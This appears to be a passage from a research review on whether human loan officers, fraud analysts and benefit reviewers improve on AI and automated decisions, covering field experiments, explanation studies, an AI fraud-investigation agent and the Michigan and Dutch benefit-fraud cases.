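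The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
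| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers' decisions earned about 9% more profit than the AI's recommendations would have, though they earned less on about 43% of the loans. Much of the gain came from lending more. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company made a profit of 5,933. Chen and colleagues assume the borrower would have drawn half as much with half the limit, which would have earned 3,491 yuan on the AI's terms. They credit the officer with the difference of 2,442 yuan.

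But each 100 yuan lent earned 5.93 yuan on the officer's terms and would have earned 6.98 on the AI's. The officer earned more in total only because she lent twice as much, and her decision was better for the company only if it couldn't have made more than 2,442 yuan by lending the other 50,000 to somebody else. The larger loan helps a company with money to spare and few good borrowers, but it may leave a company that is short of funds worse off.

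In a discussion of the paper, Liu (2026) objects most to how Chen and colleagues treat default. They assume that each borrower would have been as likely to default on the AI's terms as on the officer's. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower defaults because the debt is too large, they assume that the smaller loan would have failed too, which understates the harm the officer did. They apply the same assumption to borrowers the AI would have refused. They suppose that the company would have lent the money to other people at the average rate, but they still use the actual borrower's repayments. As a result, their calculation leaves out the benefit when the AI's refusal would have prevented a default.

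The damage to the estimates may be limited because this company nearly always recovers the principal. It contacts late payers' relatives and business associates, sues if that fails, and operates in a country without personal bankruptcy. The main patterns also held among loans that never defaulted, though that comparison excludes the cases where a bad override would do the most harm. A bank that often loses the whole principal shouldn't expect its officers' overrides to be as profitable.

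Chen and colleagues' evidence is stronger when they compare some of the officers' decisions with others. They used the officers' written comments to identify soft information, and other records to identify loans on which officers might have had poor incentives or poor judgement. The table shows their estimates, converted into yuan per 100,000 yuan lent. A positive figure means that officers added more profit, relative to the AI's recommendation, on that type of loan than on other loans.

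| Type of loan | Share of loans | Difference in what officers added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comments mention support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +460 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
| Comments are unusually long | 25.3% | +370 |
| Comments discuss the business's prospects | 14.1% | +220 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +220 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1,000 |
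| Officer is behind on the day's approvals | 41.1% | −700 |
| Sales staff handling the application are in a remote area | 12.6% | −600 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1,470 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | 17.6% | −480 |
| Officer approves the loan around a public holiday | 5.0% | −380 |
| Officer approves the loan at a peak hour | 25.6% | −230 |

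The officer who knew about the roadworks outside the bakery had an explanation for its odd cash flow. In one real case, an officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. Such explanations are a better reason for an override than a general impression of the borrower, because a colleague can check them.

Even so, the figures for soft information are probably too high. Officers had to justify their decisions in writing, so one who wanted to lend far more than the AI recommended had reason to write more and to mention whatever favoured the borrower. Because estimated profit is higher for larger loans, such comments would be associated with higher estimated profit even if the information in them were worthless. When Chen and colleagues assumed instead that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the AI's limit, or all of that limit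 if it was smaller, only two of the five soft-information effects remained statistically significant. They consider that assumption unrealistic because borrowers with higher limits draw more.

Liu gives another reason to expect the soft-information effects to be too high. The data cover only approved loans, because the company interprets Chinese privacy law as barring it from keeping records of rejected applicants. If officers approve a doubtful loan only when they have heard something good about the borrower, the comparison leaves out cases where they heard something bad, or heard something good and were wrong to ignore it. The company told the researchers that officers rarely reject anyone the AI approves. Liu asks for the numbers, and suggests that the problem is small if these rejections are under 5% of cases but serious at 20% or 30%.

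### Officers' own interests

An officer can know more than the model and still make worse decisions if her interests differ from the lender's. Officers in China added less profit when the borrower came from their own province. Favouritism seems the more likely explanation, because they should have added more profit if shared origins had mainly helped them learn about borrowers. They also added less when they were behind their colleagues on the day's approvals. The company encouraged this rivalry by showing everyone's progress in real time on a screen in the meeting room.

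Until July 2024, the company did not explicitly count loan quality when it evaluated officers. It then gave equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. After the change, comments about family support and business prospects were linked to larger gains in profit. The losses linked to shared origins and remote areas were no longer significant, but the loss linked to being behind on approvals grew.

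This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, which also separated the officers' department from its sales department at around the same time, so the new pay rule may explain only part of the improvement. The result still suggests that a lender can make better use of officers' soft information by holding them accountable for bad loans.

The companies in Costello and colleagues' experiment had a different reason to take risks. They were giving credit to customers who bought their goods, and a generous credit limit helps to win orders. Among customers with many competing suppliers, the companies with the slider had more late payments than the control group, and the customers' outside credit scores fell by 1.2 points more. But orders across all their customers grew by 68% more than the control group's. The researchers couldn't trace the extra orders to particular customers, so they don't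 know whether the additional sales justified the risk. A manager who looked only at late payments could easily mistake a deliberate commercial choice for poor judgement.

### Showing officers the model's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators assessed loan applications together with an algorithm. The experiment varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. The evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, although the size of the benefit differed among the four conditions.

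Lu explained the results in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), but didn't say how large they were. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases where evaluators corrected its mistakes. Seeing the rationale made their disagreements with the algorithm more selective and more likely to be right, but not much more frequent. The evaluators wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who went on to default. In signal detection terms, the rationale seems to have improved their sensitivity more than it changed their criterion.

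Evaluators made their best overrides when the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other or didn't fit the case. If the model recommends refusing the bakery but highlights mostly favourable factors, the officer has a reason to doubt it about this particular loan. A general distrust of algorithms would lead her to override good and bad recommendations alike. Wang and colleagues found that evaluators disagreed more with the algorithm when they judged loans differently from it. They also found that this difference did not improve decisions and that too much disagreement made them worse.

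Loan officers may need both the AI's explanations and a large volume of information to improve on its decisions. *1 + 1 > 2?* reports an experiment at a large Asian microloan company in which evaluators given only one of these did not improve on the machine's decisions. Evaluators given both significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine deciding alone. An explanation can show a loan officer that the model marked an applicant down for one bad quarter, but she needs to know that roadworks caused it to see why the model gave it too much weight.

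Loan officers may also avoid learning why an AI made its prediction. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers and decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans, using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when Chan described them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics, so they probably didn't want to learn something that would make them uncomfortable with a profitable decision.

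In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. If a bank puts explanations behind an optional button, its officers may therefore seldom press it, largely regardless of how useful the explanations are.

### Reviewers with nothing extra to go on

In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) argue that people can improve on an algorithm even when they see the same information as the algorithm. They used data from 2007 to 2020 from LendingClub, a US platform that connected borrowers with lenders. An algorithm set each borrower's interest rate, and the platform randomly chose some borrowers for verification, which allowed a person to review the rate. Woo and colleagues compared borrowers who went through verification with borrowers who did not but had identical credit profiles in the data.

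Borrowers who went through human review paid significantly higher rates, and the human adjustments helped predict who would default beyond what the algorithm's own rate predicted. Higher rates could also cause some defaults by making loans harder to repay. To separate the two effects, the researchers used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding that changed interest rates for reasons unrelated to individual borrowers. They concluded that most of the link between the adjustments and defaults came from reviewers spotting risky borrowers.

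Reviewers may also have added a safety margin. In the researchers' model, a reviewer loses more by setting a rate too low than by setting it too high. Suppose each point too low costs her three times as much as each point too high. Her best choice is then the rate she is 75% sure is high enough, even if her best guess is lower. Her adjustments would still predict default if she raised rates more for riskier borrowers, but many borrowers would pay more than their risk justified. Better prediction of default is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than higher profit is.

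The claim that reviewers had no extra information is also doubtful, since verifying a borrower often means asking for documents. LendingClub chose some borrowers for verification at random but required it for others. If the verified group includes people the platform had a reason to check, that group might have defaulted more often no matter who set the rates. Matching on credit profiles removes this problem only if the reason for checking appears in the profile.

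The European Commission's experiment is a clearer case of people who had no facts beyond the AI's, and they did not improve on its decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. Each added up sets of numbers for five minutes, then received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant had performed, including those the professionals later turned down.

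Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, based on the applicants' age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score. Bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had repaid, and personnel staff's pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had got right. About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed the AI's grade for each characteristic, so participants could see its reasons.

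Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but people with an AI earned no more than people without one.

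The AIs still affected which applicants participants chose. Without AI, participants tended to favour women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men instead. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce discrimination by nationality. So an AI can influence people's choices even when they mostly ignore it, and warning them that it may be biased does little to prevent this.

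Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who said they could judge softer qualities and an applicant's particular circumstances better than an AI. The experiment gave them no chance to do so, because the model already included everything they knew about each applicant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experienced people override too much when they have no extra information, but it can't show how well they would do after talking with a borrower for half an hour.

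### When customers can reject the advice

People can also add value without making a better decision. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from an AI alone with advice from an AI and a banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice. Customers were more likely to follow advice when a banker was involved, especially when the decision was risky, and they ended up better off.

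The bankers helped mainly by getting customers to take sound advice. Loan officers have less opportunity to help this way, because an applicant can't ignore a refusal. If the advice had been bad, customers would presumably have lost money because they were more willing to follow a banker.

### Why the studies disagree

The lending studies differ in what people knew, what they stood to gain, whether they saw an explanation of the model's output, and what the researchers counted as success.

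| Study | Did people have extra information? | Incentives | Model's reasons | Outcome | Did people improve on the AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costello and colleagues | Often | Safe credit, but also sales | Not tested | Late payments, credit scores, orders | Yes, for little-known private firms |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, from an interview | Number of loans; quality too from July 2024 | Not tested | Estimated profit | Slightly, on average |
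| Wang and colleagues | Limited or rich information | Not varied | Shown to some | Accuracy, wrongful rejections | Yes |
| Woo and colleagues | Supposedly none | Not measured | Not tested | Default | Yes, in predicting default |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | None | Small payment for applicant's performance | Shown | Earnings, discrimination | No |

Differences in whether loan officers improve on AI credit decisions are best explained by whether the officers have information the model lacks. Costello and colleagues randomised discretion and found that it helped only with firms on which the model had little data. Chen and colleagues found that officers added more value when they recorded soft information. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had no such information and added no value. The LendingClub result is the exception, but its reviewers may have learned something from verification.

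Showing people the model's reasons seems to help them use extra information, but not to substitute for it. The Commission's participants saw the AI's reasons and still overrode it badly, just as explanations alone added nothing at the microloan company. Incentives explain less of the difference between studies, because only Chen and colleagues observed a change in how lenders evaluated real officers. Incentives are more useful for explaining why the same officers did well on some loans and badly on others.

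Whether loan officers improve on AI decisions can depend on which outcome is measured. In Chen and colleagues' example, an officer who doubles a sound borrower's credit limit at a lower interest rate may raise total profit but lower the return on each yuan lent. In the Commission's experiment, the generic AI was more accurate than the fair one (92% against 85% in the loan task, by a measure that may overstate both), so a reviewer who corrected its discrimination could have made fairer choices but earned less. Lu uses "fairness" to mean rejecting fewer people who would have repaid, whereas Gaudeul and colleagues measured whether people treated men and women, or Germans and Italians, differently. An officer who overturned rejections of good applicants from only one group could improve the first kind of fairness and worsen the second.

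### Were the officers overconfident?

None of these results is based on a measure of overconfidence. Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants about their confidence but report no result on it. They describe the low use of the AI as algorithm aversion, but they didn't test whether participants would have accepted the same advice from a colleague. Overconfidence could therefore explain the result equally well.

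Chen and colleagues infer algorithm aversion from two findings. Officers added less profit when borrowers had loans elsewhere, which made the case more complex and gave the AI more of an advantage. They also added less after asking for documents the AI had already processed. Both findings have other possible explanations, since complex debts are hard for anyone to judge, and a careful officer might want to read the accounts herself. The second effect was also no longer significant once the researchers included all their measures together. One officer did tell them that, with over ten years' experience, "we have better judgement than the model", but one remark can't show how common that belief was.

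The change in evaluation at the Chinese lender offers a better clue. Once defaults counted against officers, the losses linked to both signs of algorithm aversion grew, as one would expect if officers sincerely believed that their own judgement was better and relied on it more when loan quality mattered more to them. Officers who knew that the AI was better at judging complex debts should have followed it more closely after the change. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the company reorganised its departments at about the same time, and officers might also have become more cautious in ways that reduced profit.

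## Do fraud analysts improve on AI alerts?

A model's risk score helps fraud analysts work faster, and explanations of the score make them more confident, but experiments with professional analysts have not clearly shown that either reduces the cost of their mistakes. There is less evidence than for lending, and the two main experiments, from 2021 and 2022, used the same three analysts.

### How fraud review differs from lending

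Most payments that fraud analysts check are legitimate. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) cites an industry estimate that false alerts take up about 27% of the hours worked by financial crime teams. Analysts in the experiments spent about a minute on each payment, whereas the loan officers in China interviewed each applicant for half an hour.

Fraudsters also adapt. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* that fraudsters can discover that a retailer's checks are lax and then defraud it more often. An analyst who did well last month may therefore do worse this month without becoming less careful.

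Analysts also get patchy feedback. Cardholders usually dispute fraudulent payments, but a customer whose honest payment is declined may use another card or shop elsewhere, and the analyst won't hear about it. The online retailer that Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with could not tell from its data how often wrongly declined customers bought the goods anyway, so the researchers assumed that half did.

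### The review band

The retailer has too many payments to check them all by hand, so it mainly sends its analysts those whose model scores are inconclusive. The model scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). The scores in between form the review band, where about 15% of payments are fraudulent.

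In the review band, the model hasn't recommended anything, so analysts have nothing to override, unlike when they decide whether to release a payment the model has already held. Researchers therefore can't calculate rates of over-reliance or under-reliance for the review band, but they can measure how well analysts tell fraud from honest payments and what the mistakes cost.

An analyst can approve a payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the cost of each choice from the retailer's data and from conversations with the analysts:

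- Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value. The retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge to the card processor and risks attracting more fraud.
- Declining an honest payment costs 0.8 times its value. There is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future purchases are worth three times the payment (0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8).
- Escalating a payment takes ten minutes of extra work, after which the researchers assume that the senior analyst makes the right decision.

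If $p$ is the probability of fraud, declining is cheaper than approving when

$$3p > 0.8(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above 21%. An analyst should therefore decline many payments that are probably honest.

Escalation looks worth the money on the same figures. Approving a $100 payment with a 15% chance of being fraudulent has an expected cost of $45, and ten minutes of a senior analyst's time is likely to cost much less. But the estimates of long-term losses are rough, and a retailer with a long queue and few senior analysts can't escalate everything.

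### The 2021 experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional analysts to review 1,300 of this retailer's payments, all from the review band. Half of the payments were fraudulent. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the data on each payment, such as the shipping address and the time since the last transaction. The second stage added the model's score. The third added an explanation, which listed the six factors that most affected the score, with those that raised suspicion in red and those that lowered it in green. Three widely used programs (LIME, TreeInterpreter and SHAP) generated the explanations.

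| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest payments declined | Seconds per payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 60 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 45 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 46 |

The score made analysts 25% faster but cut their accuracy by 11 points, to about chance level. Explanations seemed to recover between half and four-fifths of that loss.

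Neither result is secure. The fall in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant only at the looser threshold of 0.10 that Jesus and colleagues used. The recovery was not significant even at that threshold. The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences.

Jesus and colleagues suggest that seeing the model's score could make an analyst's decisions worse because these scores are so close to the threshold. She already knows that the model is unsure about a payment, because otherwise the payment probably wouldn't be in her queue. A score of 560 adds little to that, and it may distract her from the shipping address.

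The sample also put the analysts at a disadvantage. With the score, they approved about 77% of the payments. This would be reasonable in their normal work, where about 85% of the payments they review are honest. But half of the payments in the sample were fraudulent, so approving 77% guaranteed that more than half of the fraud got through.

Accuracy therefore mixes how cautious the analysts were with how well they could spot fraud. The sensitivity measure $d'$, applied here to fraud instead of AI errors, was about 0.64 with data only, 0.18 with the score and 0.68 with the score and SHAP. So analysts with SHAP seem to have distinguished fraudulent from legitimate payments about as well as they had with data only. They were slightly less accurate because they declined fewer payments.

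### The 2022 experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues thought the 2021 design was too unlike the real job, so they ran a new version with the same three analysts and payments new to each of them. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate, and used 500 payments in each condition, up from 200 or 300. Two new conditions had fake explanations, one with randomly chosen factors and one with irrelevant factors, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

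They measured success by cost as well as accuracy. Their main measure is the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes lost:

$$\text{revenue lost} = \frac{3 \times \text{value of fraud approved} + 0.8 \times \text{value of honest payments declined}}{4 \times \text{value of all honest payments}}.$$

The 4 in the denominator is the value of an honest payment itself plus the customer's future purchases.

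| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest payments declined | Escalated | Seconds per payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 66 |
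| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 58 |
| With random factors | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56 |
| With irrelevant factors | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62 |

This time the score made analysts 5.6 points more accurate (p = 0.03), but it hardly changed the revenue lost. Analysts declined fewer legitimate payments but caught no more fraud, and declining a legitimate payment costs less than missing a fraudulent one.

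None of the explanations significantly reduced lost revenue or improved accuracy over the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower. The fake explanations led to about the same losses as the real ones.

Approving every payment in the review band would have been 85% accurate, higher than the analysts' accuracy in any condition. But analysts with the score did better on revenue. They lost about 9% of possible revenue, while approving everything would have lost about 13% if fraudulent and honest payments had the same average value. It is unclear whether the analysts improved on the model, because the model did not decide these payments alone in any condition. A single score cut-off, such as 560, might have done as well as the analysts.

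The score also saved less of the analysts' own time than the table suggests. The reported times include 600 seconds for each escalation, so the fall in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved, and the analysts' reviews became only about 6 seconds shorter. Fewer escalations are good for the retailer if analysts now get those payments right by themselves, but the experiment doesn't show whether they did.

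The conditions again came in a fixed order, with the fake explanations last. Analysts approved 72% of payments at the start and about 86% in the last two conditions, while the share of fraud they caught fell. Boredom or familiarity could account for these changes as well as the explanations could. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments, so even a ten-point difference in fraud caught could be due to chance.

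### Surer, but not better

The 2022 analysts were sure of 12% of their decisions when they saw only the data, 24% when they also saw the score, and 36% when they saw the score with a LIME explanation. Losses were highest with the LIME explanations, but not significantly higher than with the score alone. With fake explanations, the analysts were about as confident as with the score alone, but they rated the information much poorer. They didn't escalate more payments, so noticing that an explanation was poor did not make them more cautious.

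The experiment shows that explanations can raise analysts' confidence without improving their decisions, which is a problem for a manager who uses confidence to decide what to recheck. The figures don't prove that the analysts were overconfident. Analysts who are right about 82% of the time and sure only 24% of the time could easily be underconfident. Testing their calibration would require knowing how accurate they were on the decisions they were sure about.

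A larger follow-up study found the same pattern. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people to compare eight versions of the calculation behind SHAP. The versions differ in what they assume about a factor when they leave it out to measure its importance. None significantly improved accuracy over showing no explanation, but three clearly increased the odds of a higher confidence rating, by about 50% to 60%.

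People in this study also had trouble noticing when the model had misled them or when a case was hard. For each unit of error in the model's score, the odds that they made the right decision fell by about 80%, but the odds of a higher confidence rating fell by only 20%. Some cases are hard for people and models alike, so over-reliance doesn't explain all of the drop in accuracy. Only 5 of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and only one of the five data sets concerned fraud, so the results are more informative about explanations in general than about fraud teams.

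The analysts in the 2022 experiment suggested reasons why explanations hadn't helped. One carefully checked each explanation against the data, and another said they would stop using explanations that made no sense. The analysts wanted to know how accurate earlier explanations had been. They also said they normally get regular feedback at work, including examples of payments they got wrong. The experiment gave them no feedback, so it doesn't rule out that analysts would learn to use explanations better over time.

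### Anti-money-laundering teams

Recent evidence on anti-money-laundering analysts comes from systems in use, not controlled experiments. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who move criminal money through their own accounts. A model picks out suspicious accounts, and a language model writes a short explanation of why each one looks risky. Three full-time analysts used the system for a month. The share of alerts worth raising rose from 61% under the previous rules to over 89%, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. That would mean good alerts doubled, from about 129 to 269, and false ones fell from about 82 to 33.

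How impressive this is depends on who decided which alerts were good. If it was the analysts, as is usual for this kind of measure, they decided after reading a narrative that gave reasons for suspicion. The yield would rise if the alerts were better, or if the narratives persuaded analysts to confirm weak ones. The analysts reported that the narratives gave them "clear guidance" and made triage easier, which fits either explanation. The bank could test this by hiding the narrative on a random half of the alerts and having someone else investigate a sample from each half.

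Other systems change the work in different ways. Halford, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a scoring model for managing money laundering transactions using machine learning*, tested a score for predicting which alerts will prove false, partly to reduce analysts' workload. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes AI agents that draft reports of suspicious activity for investigators to review and refine. An investigator who edits a fluent draft may correct what is in it but make an omission error by overlooking what it leaves out.

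Few researchers have checked how people use such tools. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, examined 18 works on language models in fraud detection and investigation. Only three had evidence from people who used or reviewed the output, and none reported calibration. Banks may know more than they publish, because publishing how they catch fraud would help fraudsters.

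### An AI agent that investigates cases

If analysts are short of time, an AI agent could gather the evidence and recommend a decision. Sharma tested this on 60 simulated mobile-money payments, half of them fraudulent, that a classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an older language model. For each payment, it could look up the details, the classifier's score and the main reasons for it, the other accounts involved, and the most similar known cases. It then answered "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and wrote a rationale.

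The agent was right on 39 of the 60 cases. It would have been right on 43 if it had labeled a payment as fraud whenever the classifier's score was at least 0.5. It overruled the classifier eight times, each time clearing a payment the classifier had flagged as fraud, and six of those decisions were wrong. It never escalated a case.

One of the agent's mistakes involved a payment of about 411,567, with a score of 0.677, to an account that had received money from nine different senders. In its rationale, the agent called the score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious. But it cleared the payment because the payment resembled a known honest one more closely than a known fraudulent one. It gave this kind of reason in all eight departures.

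Sharma concludes that the coherent rationale was a source of misplaced confidence. This is plausible but untested, since no analysts read the rationales. A reviewer might have noticed that the agent had dismissed what it called its strongest evidence. The experiments on explanations give some reason to doubt this, because a sensible-looking explanation made analysts more confident without making them more accurate.

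The evidence against the agent's judgement is also weak. A split of six to two could easily be chance (p = 0.29), and a newer model might do better. The test used an even mix of fraudulent and honest payments, whereas only about 0.18% of payments in a similar band of scores in the full data were fraudulent. If the agent cleared payments there at the same rates as in the test, then of every 10,000 payments it would wrongly clear about 4 fraudulent ones and rightly clear about 665 honest ones, so nearly all of its departures would be correct.

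That still wouldn't make the agent useful. In the test it cleared 20% of the fraudulent payments and 7% of the honest ones, so it overruled the classifier more often when the classifier had correctly flagged a payment. Clearing the same number of payments at random would have let less fraud through. Anyone assessing such an agent should therefore compare the results of its overrides with those of a simple change in the classifier's threshold, and not just count how many overrides are right.

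Sharma then tried a rule that sends a case to a person when the agent contradicts a fairly confident classifier. The rule caught only 2 of the agent's 21 errors, even though Sharma designed it after seeing them.

### Michigan's fraud findings

People whom a public agency wrongly accuses of fraud may have no income besides their benefits. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the software searched claimants' records for discrepancies, sent them questionnaires, decided whether they had committed fraud, and collected money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. In many cases, no person looked at the evidence before the software decided.

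MiDAS followed sets of if-then rules called logic trees. According to a federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw, these rules treated an unreturned questionnaire or certain multiple-choice answers as grounds for a fraud finding. The claimant then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final.

The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that claimants had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency (2017), in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, published the results:

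| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer raised the case | 22,589 | 44% |

These official figures are better than the often-quoted 93% error rate, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported from an earlier check of only some of the cases.

The state did not assign cases to investigators at random, and MiDAS may have sent them cases with stronger evidence, so we can't conclude that investigators halved the error rate. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the claimant was owed the money. According to the state, in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

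In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained the first 6,872 reversals of fraud determinations in cases that had involved staff. In 72% of them, the agency had spread a claimant's earnings evenly over a quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Spreading the earnings makes it look as if they earned $500 every week, including the eight when they claimed to have no work.

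An investigator who applied this method carefully would have made the same mistake every time. Without these cases, the reversal rate at that stage would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In those cases, a curious investigator with time to make a phone call might have changed the outcome.

Many of the people who worked with MiDAS had no power to correct it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarised their testimony in a later opinion, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The head of the agency's policy unit, a lawyer, said he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud but the agency had not listened. The head of the unit that collected overpayments had no part in deciding who had committed fraud and could not stop collection. When claimants phoned to dispute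 a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

Employees told the agency's director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, and their warnings eventually led her to have automatic fraud decisions switched off around August 2015.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials checked the riskiest ones by hand. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score, so they did not know what to check. Because people reviewed the flagged applications, the Dutch case, unlike Michigan's, has no group of computer-only fraud findings for comparison.

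The rules caused much of the harm. The Dutch parliament's 2020 inquiry, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised an all-or-nothing approach under which parents could have to repay their entire benefit because of a small error or missing paperwork. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros, so an official who correctly found a form incomplete could still help to ruin a family.

### What better reviewers could have changed

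The experiments with fraud analysts concern how a score or an explanation affects a reviewer's judgment. Better calibration might help reviewers decide which payments to escalate. It could have done little for most of the people MiDAS accused, because no reviewer saw their cases, and the investigators who did see cases worked under a rule that produced false findings.

Any overconfidence in Michigan may have been among the managers. The agency's director testified that despite bad press she was unaware of any issues with MiDAS, and that "it did what we thought it was to do". But one remark made years later is poor evidence of what she believed at the time, and nobody measured her confidence or anyone else's.

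Incentives also differed. A retailer that declines an honest payment may lose the sale, so it has a reason to look for false alarms. When Michigan wrongly found someone guilty of fraud, it could collect repayments and penalties unless the person protested. The state had to refund more than $20.8 million, but only after lawmakers and others pressed it to re-examine the cases.

The burden of proof probably mattered more than how carefully anyone reviewed the cases. While MiDAS was deciding cases, a claimant who did nothing was found guilty of fraud. In the 2017 review, the agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, so missing evidence now counted in the claimant's favour. The agency admitted that it often had difficulty getting those records from employers, and a claimant with 30 days to protest would probably have had more.

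## What should reviewers see, and in what order?

A bank can change what its loan officer sees without retraining the model or replacing the officer. It could hide the bakery's 12% risk of default until she has recorded her own estimate, explain where the 12% came from, show only "above the limit" instead of the number, or warn her that the model is sometimes wrong. Some of these designs make reviewers follow the AI more often and others make them question it, so a design that improves one reviewer's decisions can worsen another's.

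### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

Cognitive forcing designs make people think about a case before they can accept an AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of them in an experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs helped people more if they enjoyed thinking hard.

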